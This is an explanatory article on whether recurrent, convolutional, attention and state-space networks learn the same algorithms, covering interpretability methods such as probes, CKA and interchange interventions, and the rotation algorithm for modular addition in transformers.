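# Do recurrent, convolutional and attention networks converge on the same algorithms?

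## The three kinds of network and how their workings are read

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The designer chooses the architecture, which is the pattern of operations that use the weights, but not how the trained network does its task. Researchers have to work that out by examining the trained network.

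Most networks that process sequences, such as sentences or sound recordings, belong to one of three families. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running summary forward. Convolutional networks slide a small filter along the sequence. Attention networks, of which the transformer is the most prominent, let each position draw directly on any earlier one. Most large language models are transformers. All three families can learn many of the same tasks. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain trained networks in terms people can understand, study whether the families perform these tasks in the same way. The answer depends on the task and on how detailed the comparison is.

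### How information moves between positions

A sequence model splits its input into tokens (for text, words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A layer does much of its computation on each token separately. Recurrent, convolutional and attention networks differ in the step that lets tokens affect one another.

A recurrent network has a hidden state h of fixed size and updates it at each token:

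hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector of token t, W and U are weight matrices, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The LSTM and the GRU, two long-established designs, add gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps.

A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over a window of k neighbouring tokens, with the same weights at every position:

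yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + … + wₖ₋₁xₜ₋ₖ₊₁

In an attention layer, each token yields three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position t is an average of the values up to that point,

yₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, with aₜⱼ proportional to exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of a key. Dividing the exponentials by their total makes the weights aₜⱼ add up to one. This operation is the softmax, hence the name softmax attention.

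Suppose each network processes the sequence 2, 5, 1, where each token is a single number. A recurrent network that halves its state and adds the new token, with no nonlinear function, has states 2, 6 and 4. A convolution with a two-token window, which gives weight 1 to the current token and 0.5 to the one before, has outputs 2, 6 and 3.5. The third results differ because a quarter of the first token remains in the recurrent state, while the convolution's window no longer includes that token. For attention, suppose the values are the numbers themselves and the third token's query matches the first key, so that the three exponentials are 8, 1 and 1. The weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the output is 2.2. If the query matched the second key instead, the output would be 4.3. The simple recurrence and the convolution cannot change their weights in this way because their multipliers don't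 depend on what the tokens contain.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, compares the three kinds of layer by their cost, by the number of steps that must run one after another, and by the longest path a signal has to travel between two positions. For n tokens with vectors of length d, and leaving out constant factors:

| Layer | Computation | Steps in sequence | Longest path |
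|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n·d² | n | n |
| Convolutional, window k | k·n·d² | 1 | n/k or logₖ n |
| Softmax attention | n²·d | 1 | 1 |

The two figures for convolution come from different designs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives n/k, which fits stacked filters over adjacent tokens. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the logarithm, which fits filters that skip more tokens in higher layers. Short paths matter in training because the signal that corrects the weights also travels along them.

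The other difference is memory. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) treats sequence modelling as compressing the context into a smaller state. Attention does not compress the context. The model stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory and the work per new token grow with the length of the text. A recurrent network needs the same memory and time for the thousandth token as for the tenth, but it cannot recover information that its state failed to keep.

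### Where the families overlap

The boundaries are less firm than the formulas suggest. A state-space model, or SSM, is a recurrent layer without the nonlinear function between one state and the next:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ

Repeatedly substituting the first equation into itself gives yₜ = CB xₜ + CAB xₜ₋₁ + CA²B xₜ₋₂ + …, which is a convolution whose filter is as long as the sequence. The toy recurrence above is an SSM with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1. Its filter is 1, 0.5, 0.25, and applying it to the three tokens gives 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4, the same answer as before. Because the two forms are equivalent, early SSMs used the convolution for training, where the whole sequence is available at once, and the recurrence for generating output step by step.

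But when A, B and C are constant, an SSM can weigh tokens only by their distance. Gu and Dao illustrate this limit with a task called selective copying, in which the tokens to remember lie at random intervals among filler. A fixed filter can copy tokens from known distances but has trouble when the spacing varies. Mamba, the best-known SSM, therefore uses the current token to compute B, C and a step size that governs A. The layer can then keep one token and ignore another, but it can no longer be computed as a convolution, so Gu and Dao had to write a special algorithm to run the recurrence efficiently on graphics processors. A Mamba block also contains a short convolution, a small filter over the last few tokens. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) explains that the block therefore has two separate routes between positions, one local and one through the state.

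Attention can become a recurrence as well. Drop the exponential and the division from the attention formula, and the output is yₜ = Σⱼ (qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

yₜ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The matrix vₜkₜᵀ contains the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. Each token adds its matrix to S, whose size never changes, and the layer uses the query to read from S. The layer that compares a query with every earlier key computes exactly the same function as the layer that updates a fixed-size state.

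In *Transformers are RNNs* (2020), Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues derived a more general version called linear attention. It first passes queries and keys through a chosen function, and it keeps a second running sum for normalisation. Softmax attention fits this scheme only in principle, because its exponential would require an infinitely large state. The paper also cites a proof by other researchers that attention with enough parallel heads can express any convolutional layer, so attention is linked to both recurrence and convolution.

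What linear attention loses by compressing shows up in the same three tokens. Give them the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The state ends as (2, 6). A query of (1, 0) returns 2, correctly, but a query of (0, 1) returns 6, the sum of two values that share a key. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, treat this interference as the central weakness that later designs try to repair. DeltaNet first computes what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference. For the third token the state returns 5, the layer writes 1 − 5 = −4, and the state becomes (2, 1), so the new value has replaced the old one. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole state before each write:

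Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix. The layer computes αₜ and βₜ, both numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token; αₜ controls forgetting and βₜ controls the strength of the write. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single αₜ with a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the key (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *FG2-GDN*).

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount, even with better rules for writing to it, and many recent language models are hybrids that keep some softmax attention. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two layouts. Falcon-H1 runs an SSM and attention side by side in each layer and adds their outputs, while Qwen3.5 alternates whole layers, with 18 of Gated DeltaNet and 6 of softmax attention. Cerruti and colleagues measured the trade-off between loss and speed in models with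 350 million parameters. Under one training method, a pure Gated DeltaNet model reached a prediction loss of 2.433, a softmax model 2.413 and a hybrid 2.356 (lower is better). With sequences of 32,000 tokens, a training step took 0.96 seconds for the pure Gated DeltaNet model, 3.37 for the softmax model and 1.56 for the hybrid. The differences in speed are not noise, but the small difference in loss between the pure Gated DeltaNet and softmax models may be, because each loss comes from a single run.

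Hybrids have also reached very large scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the release text in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, it mixes Kimi Delta Attention with a form of softmax attention at a ratio of three to one. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear, an earlier hybrid.

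These terms are used loosely. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), for example, counts the SSM Mamba-2 as a kind of linear attention. More importantly, linear attention and softmax attention share queries, keys and values by design, so finding a similar mechanism in both is weaker evidence of convergence than finding it in an LSTM and a transformer.

### Taking a trained network apart

When a network runs, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed two units for describing them, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a picture, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. That direction is sometimes a single neuron, but often it is not. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces,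 cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as a wheel detector, a window detector and the weights that combine them into a car detector.

In transformers, much of this analysis centres on the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier ones wrote. Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, copy information from one token's stream to another's. Mamba's blocks also add their outputs to a running vector, so methods that need only a residual stream can apply there too. An LSTM has no ready-made table of attention weights, so methods that need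 one can't be applied to it directly.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some variable from a network's activations. It can show that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

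To establish that a network uses the information in a component, researchers have to interfere with it. The simplest method is ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero, or to its average, and see what the network can no longer do. Ablation shows that a component matters but reveals little about what information it carries. An interchange intervention is more specific, and Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose researchers hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, stores that sum at some location, and then adds the third. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activation at that location. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activation there with the recorded one. If the location holds the partial sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and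 a matching test succeeds for the location that holds the third number, the hypothesis correctly describes how the network computes its answer.

The prediction of 12 comes from the hypothesis and doesn't refer to attention heads or hidden states, so the same test can run on an LSTM and a transformer, and both can pass it with entirely different internals. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this idea. In this theory, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network when interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. Ablation and several other techniques are special cases.

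The 2021 paper also contains an early comparison between families, in which networks judged the logical relation between two sentences full of quantifiers and negations. A model based on BERT, a transformer, scored 88.5% on test sentences, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logical procedure that had generated the labels. An LSTM showed no such structure, but it had failed to generalize, scoring 99.4% on its training sentences and only 46.3% on the test. BERT had been pretrained on large amounts of text, while the LSTM started from random weights. Both networks would have to solve the task before the experiment could settle whether recurrence leads to a different algorithm.

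### The universality hypothesis

The question of convergence first arose within a single architecture. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a convolutional image network modelled on AlexNet from different random starting weights. The copies' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated most closely with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks almost unchanged and others in only one. On average, agreement was strongest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth. Groups of units sometimes covered the same small set of patterns even where the individual units did not match, so the amount of disagreement depended partly on whether one compared units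 or groups.

Olah and colleagues generalized the idea into what is now called the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the hypothesis speculative and their own evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that a couple of simple visual features, including curve detectors, recurred in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. All four are convolutional, so the evidence didn't address recurrent or attention networks. The weaker form of the hypothesis requires networks to share only a family of algorithms, while the stronger form requires them to share the particular features and circuits as well.

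Olah and colleagues think the answer determines what kind of science interpretability can be. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope that those models stop changing every year. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about architecture. Most work on the inner mechanisms of language models is on transformers, and it is unclear how much of it will remain useful if the architecture changes. That change is already under way in models like Kimi K3, where three in four of the layers that move information between tokens use a recurrent state instead of softmax attention.

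## What counts as the same algorithm, and how sameness is measured

Two networks can agree at four levels, and agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next.

| Level | Two networks agree if | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same output for every input | accuracy, including on inputs unlike the training examples |
| Abstract algorithm | they work through the same intermediate results | interchange interventions |
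| Representation | their activations encode those results in the same way | CKA, linear probes |
| Circuit | matching weights connect matching features | ablation, direct study of the weights |

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small task that helps separate the levels. The input is two pairs of bits. The output is 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither, and 0 otherwise. For example, 1100 and 1001 give 1, and 1110 gives 0.

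Two circuits can give the same output for all sixteen four-bit inputs and still use different algorithms. A stepwise circuit compares the bits in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compares the two results. A direct circuit computes the answer from all four bits at once. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two circuits. Both output 0 on 1,1,1,0. The intervention then replaces each circuit's result for the first pair with its value from 1,0,1,0, which is "no match". The stepwise circuit now has two mismatched pairs and outputs 1, while the direct circuit still outputs 0.

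Networks can also encode the same algorithm differently. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small neural network that follows the stepwise algorithm without any single unit for "the first pair matches". One unit holds max(0, x₁ − x₂), another holds max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the pair matches when both units are 0. Networks with identical activations can still have different circuits. For example, two networks may both store a result y in two units, as (y, y), while the later weights of one network read the first unit and the later weights of the other read the second.

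Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, named the weak and strong versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality requires agreement at all four levels, while weak universality requires it only at the first two. The networks they trained to multiply elements of mathematical groups consistently used one general method, but the building blocks of this method, called irreducible representations, varied with the random seed that set a network's starting weights. They count this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong.

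### Similarity scores

CKA is the most common way to compare representations. Researchers run the same n inputs through two networks and put the activations into two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, they compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score doesn't change if one network's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, and the networks can have different numbers of units. This makes CKA convenient for comparing architectures. A network that stores y once and a network that stores it twice have a score of 1.

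CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose two networks both represent a feature a at size 10. One also represents b at size 1, the other represents c at size 1, and the three features are uncorrelated. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, although they share only one of their two features. If the first network's answers depend on b and the second's on c, the two still score as nearly identical. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that CKA is also distorted when networks store several features in overlapping directions.

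*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA and used it to find relationships between the layers of differently built image networks. It also found that networks trained on different image sets developed similar representations, which differed from those of untrained networks. Later work shows that the score depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports that a mixed group of convolutional and attention networks scored 0.96 on one set of images and 0.68 on another. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that restricting the images to dog breeds reveals differences between architectures. With a broad range of images, any competent classifier separates dogs from cars, and that alone raises the score.

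In 2026, *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* used the measure to compare two-layer Transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, of matched capacity. The models were trained on five artificial tasks covering modular arithmetic, formal languages and retrieval, with eight seeds for each. LSTMs and GRUs consistently resembled each other more than either resembled the Transformer. The gap was especially clear on Dyck-2, a task about correctly nested brackets of two types, where a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 within the recurrent family and between 0.55 and 0.68 across families.

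The lower index is weak evidence that attention leads to a different algorithm. The recurrent networks performed substantially better than the Transformers under the study's fixed training procedure, so the index may partly reflect how well the networks learned the task. High scores are also hard to interpret. Networks with different architectures were still moderately similar when all of them performed near chance, so they can't have converged on a solution to the task. The similarity may come from shared crude heuristics or from the structure of the data.

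Large language models show a similar pattern. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems most models failed and 0.830 on those most solved. Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must resemble each other, but they acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. In a separate comparison, untrained models scored 0.864 with one another and trained models only 0.612. The models are all transformers, and much of their resemblance seems to come from that shared design rather than from anything they learned.

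### Deleting what a probe reads

A linear probe can show that the same variable is readable in an LSTM and in a transformer. To find out whether the networks use it, researchers often delete the direction that the probe reads and measure how much accuracy drops. They take a large drop to mean that the network needs the variable, and no drop to mean that it doesn't.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Jiang trained Transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Mamba on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones so far (parity), composing permutations of three objects, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Four seeds for each combination gave 60 networks. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original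 accuracy, so the activations still encoded the variable.

Jiang explains this with a variable stored twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first copy, the researcher deletes only that copy. Accuracy then collapses if the network also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Either way, the second copy of y remains, so neither result shows whether the network could do the task without y. The networks showed both patterns. Deleting one direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third on brackets, but by no more than 4.9% on parity and permutations.

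A better test repeatedly fits a linear probe for the variable and deletes the direction it reads, until no linear probe beats chance. It then removes all of those directions from the running network at once and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equal number of random directions. On parity and permutations, this test showed that most of the networks' above-chance accuracy depended on variables that had looked unused. Removing the probes' directions eliminated between 78% and 98% of that accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random directions eliminated at most 3.9%.

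The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average loss of 46% and wide variation between seeds. One of those networks still solved the task after 23 deletions had made the variable unreadable. The bracket results are harder to interpret, because the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer of 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions was also destructive. When 32 directions were deleted, the Transformer lost 83% and the two Mamba versions 56% and 67%, against less than 4% for random deletions. Random deletions caused losses of 28% in the LSTM and 14% in the GRU, so the evidence for those two is weaker. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read, and a network could still encode the variable nonlinearly.

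Researchers comparing architectures may also read one set of activations and change another. In the software Jiang used, a Mamba block returns its own output and the residual stream separately, and the stream doesn't yet include that output. Anyone who saves only the stream therefore gets the activations from before the block has contributed. These differed from the true activations by a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the network and above 0.90 at either end. In Pythia, a family of transformer language models, the last set of activations that the software reports has already passed through a final normalisation step. Jiang avoids both problems by reading and writing the residual stream immediately after each block in every architecture. Without this precaution, a difference between Mamba and a transformer could come entirely from the measurement.

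### Information that models share but may not use

Researchers can also test whether a probe trained on one network works on another. Usama and Chang trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer a problem correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes beat that baseline by only about three percentage points.

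Usama and Chang then deleted the directions most predictive of correctness, which changed only 1.5% of the models' answers. This test was limited because only 5 of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models in the main group. On the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, the figure rose to 5.5%. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. Jiang's result makes that conclusion uncertain, since other directions may have kept the same information after the deletion. But the finding is still a reason not to treat successful transfer as a sign of a shared algorithm. A probe might transfer because both models represent that a problem is difficult, even if they attempt it in different ways.

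### When any network matches any algorithm

Interchange interventions avoid many of these problems, because they test whether changing an intermediate result has the effect it would have in a particular algorithm. But the researcher first has to decide where in the network that result is. It is rarely in a single neuron, so the usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of a layer's activations and swaps values along the rotated axes. The rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the variables of the algorithm.

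Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, there is always a map that makes any given algorithm match any given network perfectly:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations.
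- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The direct circuit from the four-bit task shows how this can happen. It holds two values, d₁ (whether the first pair matches) and d₂ (the final answer). We can define a new variable b₂ that is 1 when d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Then b₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, although the circuit has no separate step for that comparison. On the input 1,1,1,0, the circuit has d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so b₂ = 0. If we set the first comparison to 0 and hold b₂ at 0, translating back gives d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The output changes to 1, as the stepwise algorithm predicts. The direct circuit failed this test earlier but passes it now because the map computes the second comparison from d₁ and d₂.

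Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in practice. In one experiment, language models had to work out who receives something in a sentence. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. With a flexible nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched this algorithm in 100% of interventions, even though they couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

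These matches were partly memorisation, since accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared while the map was being learned. A perfect map can also be hard to find even where the theorem guarantees one. On a task like the four-bit one, but with vectors instead of bits, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed at around 50% with the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues tried.

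In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is uninformative. Even a contrived map gives precise control over the network, and they are willing to call that implementation in a minimal sense. But they think an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and a map unrelated to the network's workings is unlikely to help with that. They see linear maps as one reasonable restriction, partly because later layers can easily read linearly encoded information.

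That restriction could still bias a comparison between architectures. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, and say that no one has yet shown a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear code for such a variable. If researchers allow only linear maps, an LSTM might fail a test that a transformer passes even though both follow the same steps. If they allow more flexible maps for the LSTM alone, passing the test is weaker evidence that it follows those steps. A fair comparison would use the same range of maps for both, also try them on untrained networks, and test them on inputs not used to fit them.

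### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All of these interventions start from a proposed algorithm. For many tasks nobody has a good candidate, so some researchers compare networks with each other directly. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) does this with interventions, as an alternative to correlational scores such as CKA. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test of whether two networks share an algorithm, even if nobody can describe it. They call this interpretive equivalence, and they treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

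No one can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take a network whose circuit for the task is known and change components outside that circuit, which shouldn't affect how the network does the task. They then check whether the network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Distance here is the error that remains after fitting the best linear map in each direction. If the two networks share an algorithm, each outcome should be about equally common. Over n rounds, with one comparison starting from each network, let s be the number of times that a network was closer to its own variant. The score is

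congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give twenty comparisons. If the networks can't be told apart, a network's own variant is closer in ten of them, and the score is 1. If it is closer in all twenty, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each had 100 variants. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score reflected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

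They also proved bounds that connect the distance between representations, d, with the distance between two algorithms, defined as how far apart their sets of implementations are:

(d − errors) / (L + 1) ≤ distance between algorithms ≤ d + spread₁ + spread₂ + errors

L measures how sharply representations can change when the circuit changes slightly, and each spread measures how much the implementations of one algorithm differ from one another. A vague description, such as "process the list and give the right answer", fits so many dissimilar implementations that the upper bound is uninformative. Similar representations are useful evidence only when the algorithm's description is reasonably specific.

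The method is promising for comparing architectures, but Sun and Toneva tested it only on transformers. Researchers also need to know which components lie outside the circuit, so they must still find the circuit even though they don't have to interpret it. An LSTM and a transformer might encode the same steps in ways that no linear map can connect, and the score would then be low despite a shared algorithm. Testing the method on an LSTM and a transformer hand-built to run the same algorithm would show how serious this problem is.

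### Differences within one architecture

A difference between the circuits of an LSTM and a transformer is evidence about recurrence and attention only if it is larger than the difference between the circuits of two transformers. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when the same architecture is trained again. Some variation is trivial. Trott observes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 to do the same job in two models. The head's function might carry over, however.

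Other differences are more substantial. Earlier studies cited by Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit to name the receiver, while the Pythia models share a different one. Congruity matched this division, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Both families are transformers, so a gap this large between a transformer and a recurrent network need not be due entirely to recurrence.

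Similarity scores vary just as widely. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a version of CKA corrected for statistical bias. The highest score between any two layers was 0.91 for a pair of Llama models of different sizes, but 0.18 for a Llama and a Pythia model. If a transformer and a Mamba model also scored 0.18, they would be as similar by this measure as the Llama and Pythia models, which are both transformers.

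Comparing pretrained language models can't fully isolate the effect of architecture, because the models usually also differ in training data, size and training procedure. With small networks, researchers can train every architecture on the same examples, repeat the training from several random seeds, and choose a task whose possible solutions they can work out mathematically.

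## Modular addition: rotations in transformers, feedforward networks and recurrent networks

Modular addition is a task of this kind. It works like a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The value of a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With a modulus of 113, which several studies use, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. Researchers usually train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

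The network receives a and b as tokens. Each number has its own token, and nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6. The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the p possible answers. It can memorise its training questions, but to answer the others it has to learn how the tokens relate to one another. Many networks memorise first and generalise only much later in training, a pattern researchers call grokking.

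### The rotation algorithm

The solution that trained networks tend to reach places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. It has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number a becomes w × a, where w = 360° × k/p and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. Add the two angles.
3. Score each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between the summed angle and the angle for c:

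score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. Adding a multiple of p changes the angle by whole turns, which leaves the cosine the same, so the scores depend only on the sum modulo p.

For 9 + 5 modulo 12 with frequency 1, each unit corresponds to 30°, so the angles for 9 and 5 are 270° and 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the angle for 2. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 30° ≈ 0.866.

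A network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and the coordinates of a sum come from products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1) and those of 5 are (−0.866, 0.5). The formulas give 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and 0.866 for the sine, which is the point at 60°. A weight matrix can only scale and add activations, so a nonlinear part of the network has to multiply them to form the products in the formulas. That part differs between architectures. The score for a candidate c with angle γ is cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ. This is easier to compute because cos γ and sin γ are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold.

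With one frequency, the right answer beats the runner-up by only 0.134, so a small error in the activations could change the result. A second frequency helps. At frequency 5 each number is worth 150°, so 9 and 5 become 270° and 30° once full turns are removed, and both their sum and the angle for 2 are 300°. The two frequencies agree about the right answer but not about its neighbours:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
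|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1.

When p is prime, any frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives the right answer the top score. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) places this identity at the centre of the algorithm. But for p = 113, the right answer leads by only 0.0015 at every frequency, because changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come second. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how one frequency can give a low score to a wrong answer that scores highly at another. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but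 −0.990 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, gives it a negative score.

### A transformer

Nanda and colleagues gave the first full account of this algorithm in a trained network. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 feedforward neurons on 30% of the addition questions modulo 113. The input was the sequence "a b =", and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. It soon answered the training questions perfectly, but took around 10,000 passes through them to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the others.

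Researchers looked for rotations using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 into waves. A modulus of 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. The vectors for the number tokens had substantial weight at only six of them, and the later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, described the map from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55% of the map's size. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. The network had therefore added the angles before it scored the candidate answers.

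Ablations showed that the output depends on these waves. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. This is stronger evidence than deleting the one direction that a probe reads would provide, because it shows both that the ten directions are enough and that nothing else in the neurons can replace them.

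Attention does part of the multiplication. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention almost entirely between a and b. The share that goes to a is close to 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. In two of the four heads, the values are also waves of the same frequency, so weighting them by the attention shares produces products of sines and cosines. The other two heads mainly amplify the token vectors. Of the 512 feedforward neurons, 433 also fit the algorithm, closely following a formula containing sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas increased the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

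The frequencies vary between training runs. Four more transformers, which differed only in their random seed, used three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, led to as many as nine frequencies, and the token vectors were no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Later work divides these solutions into two variants, "clock" and "pizza", which combine the angles differently.

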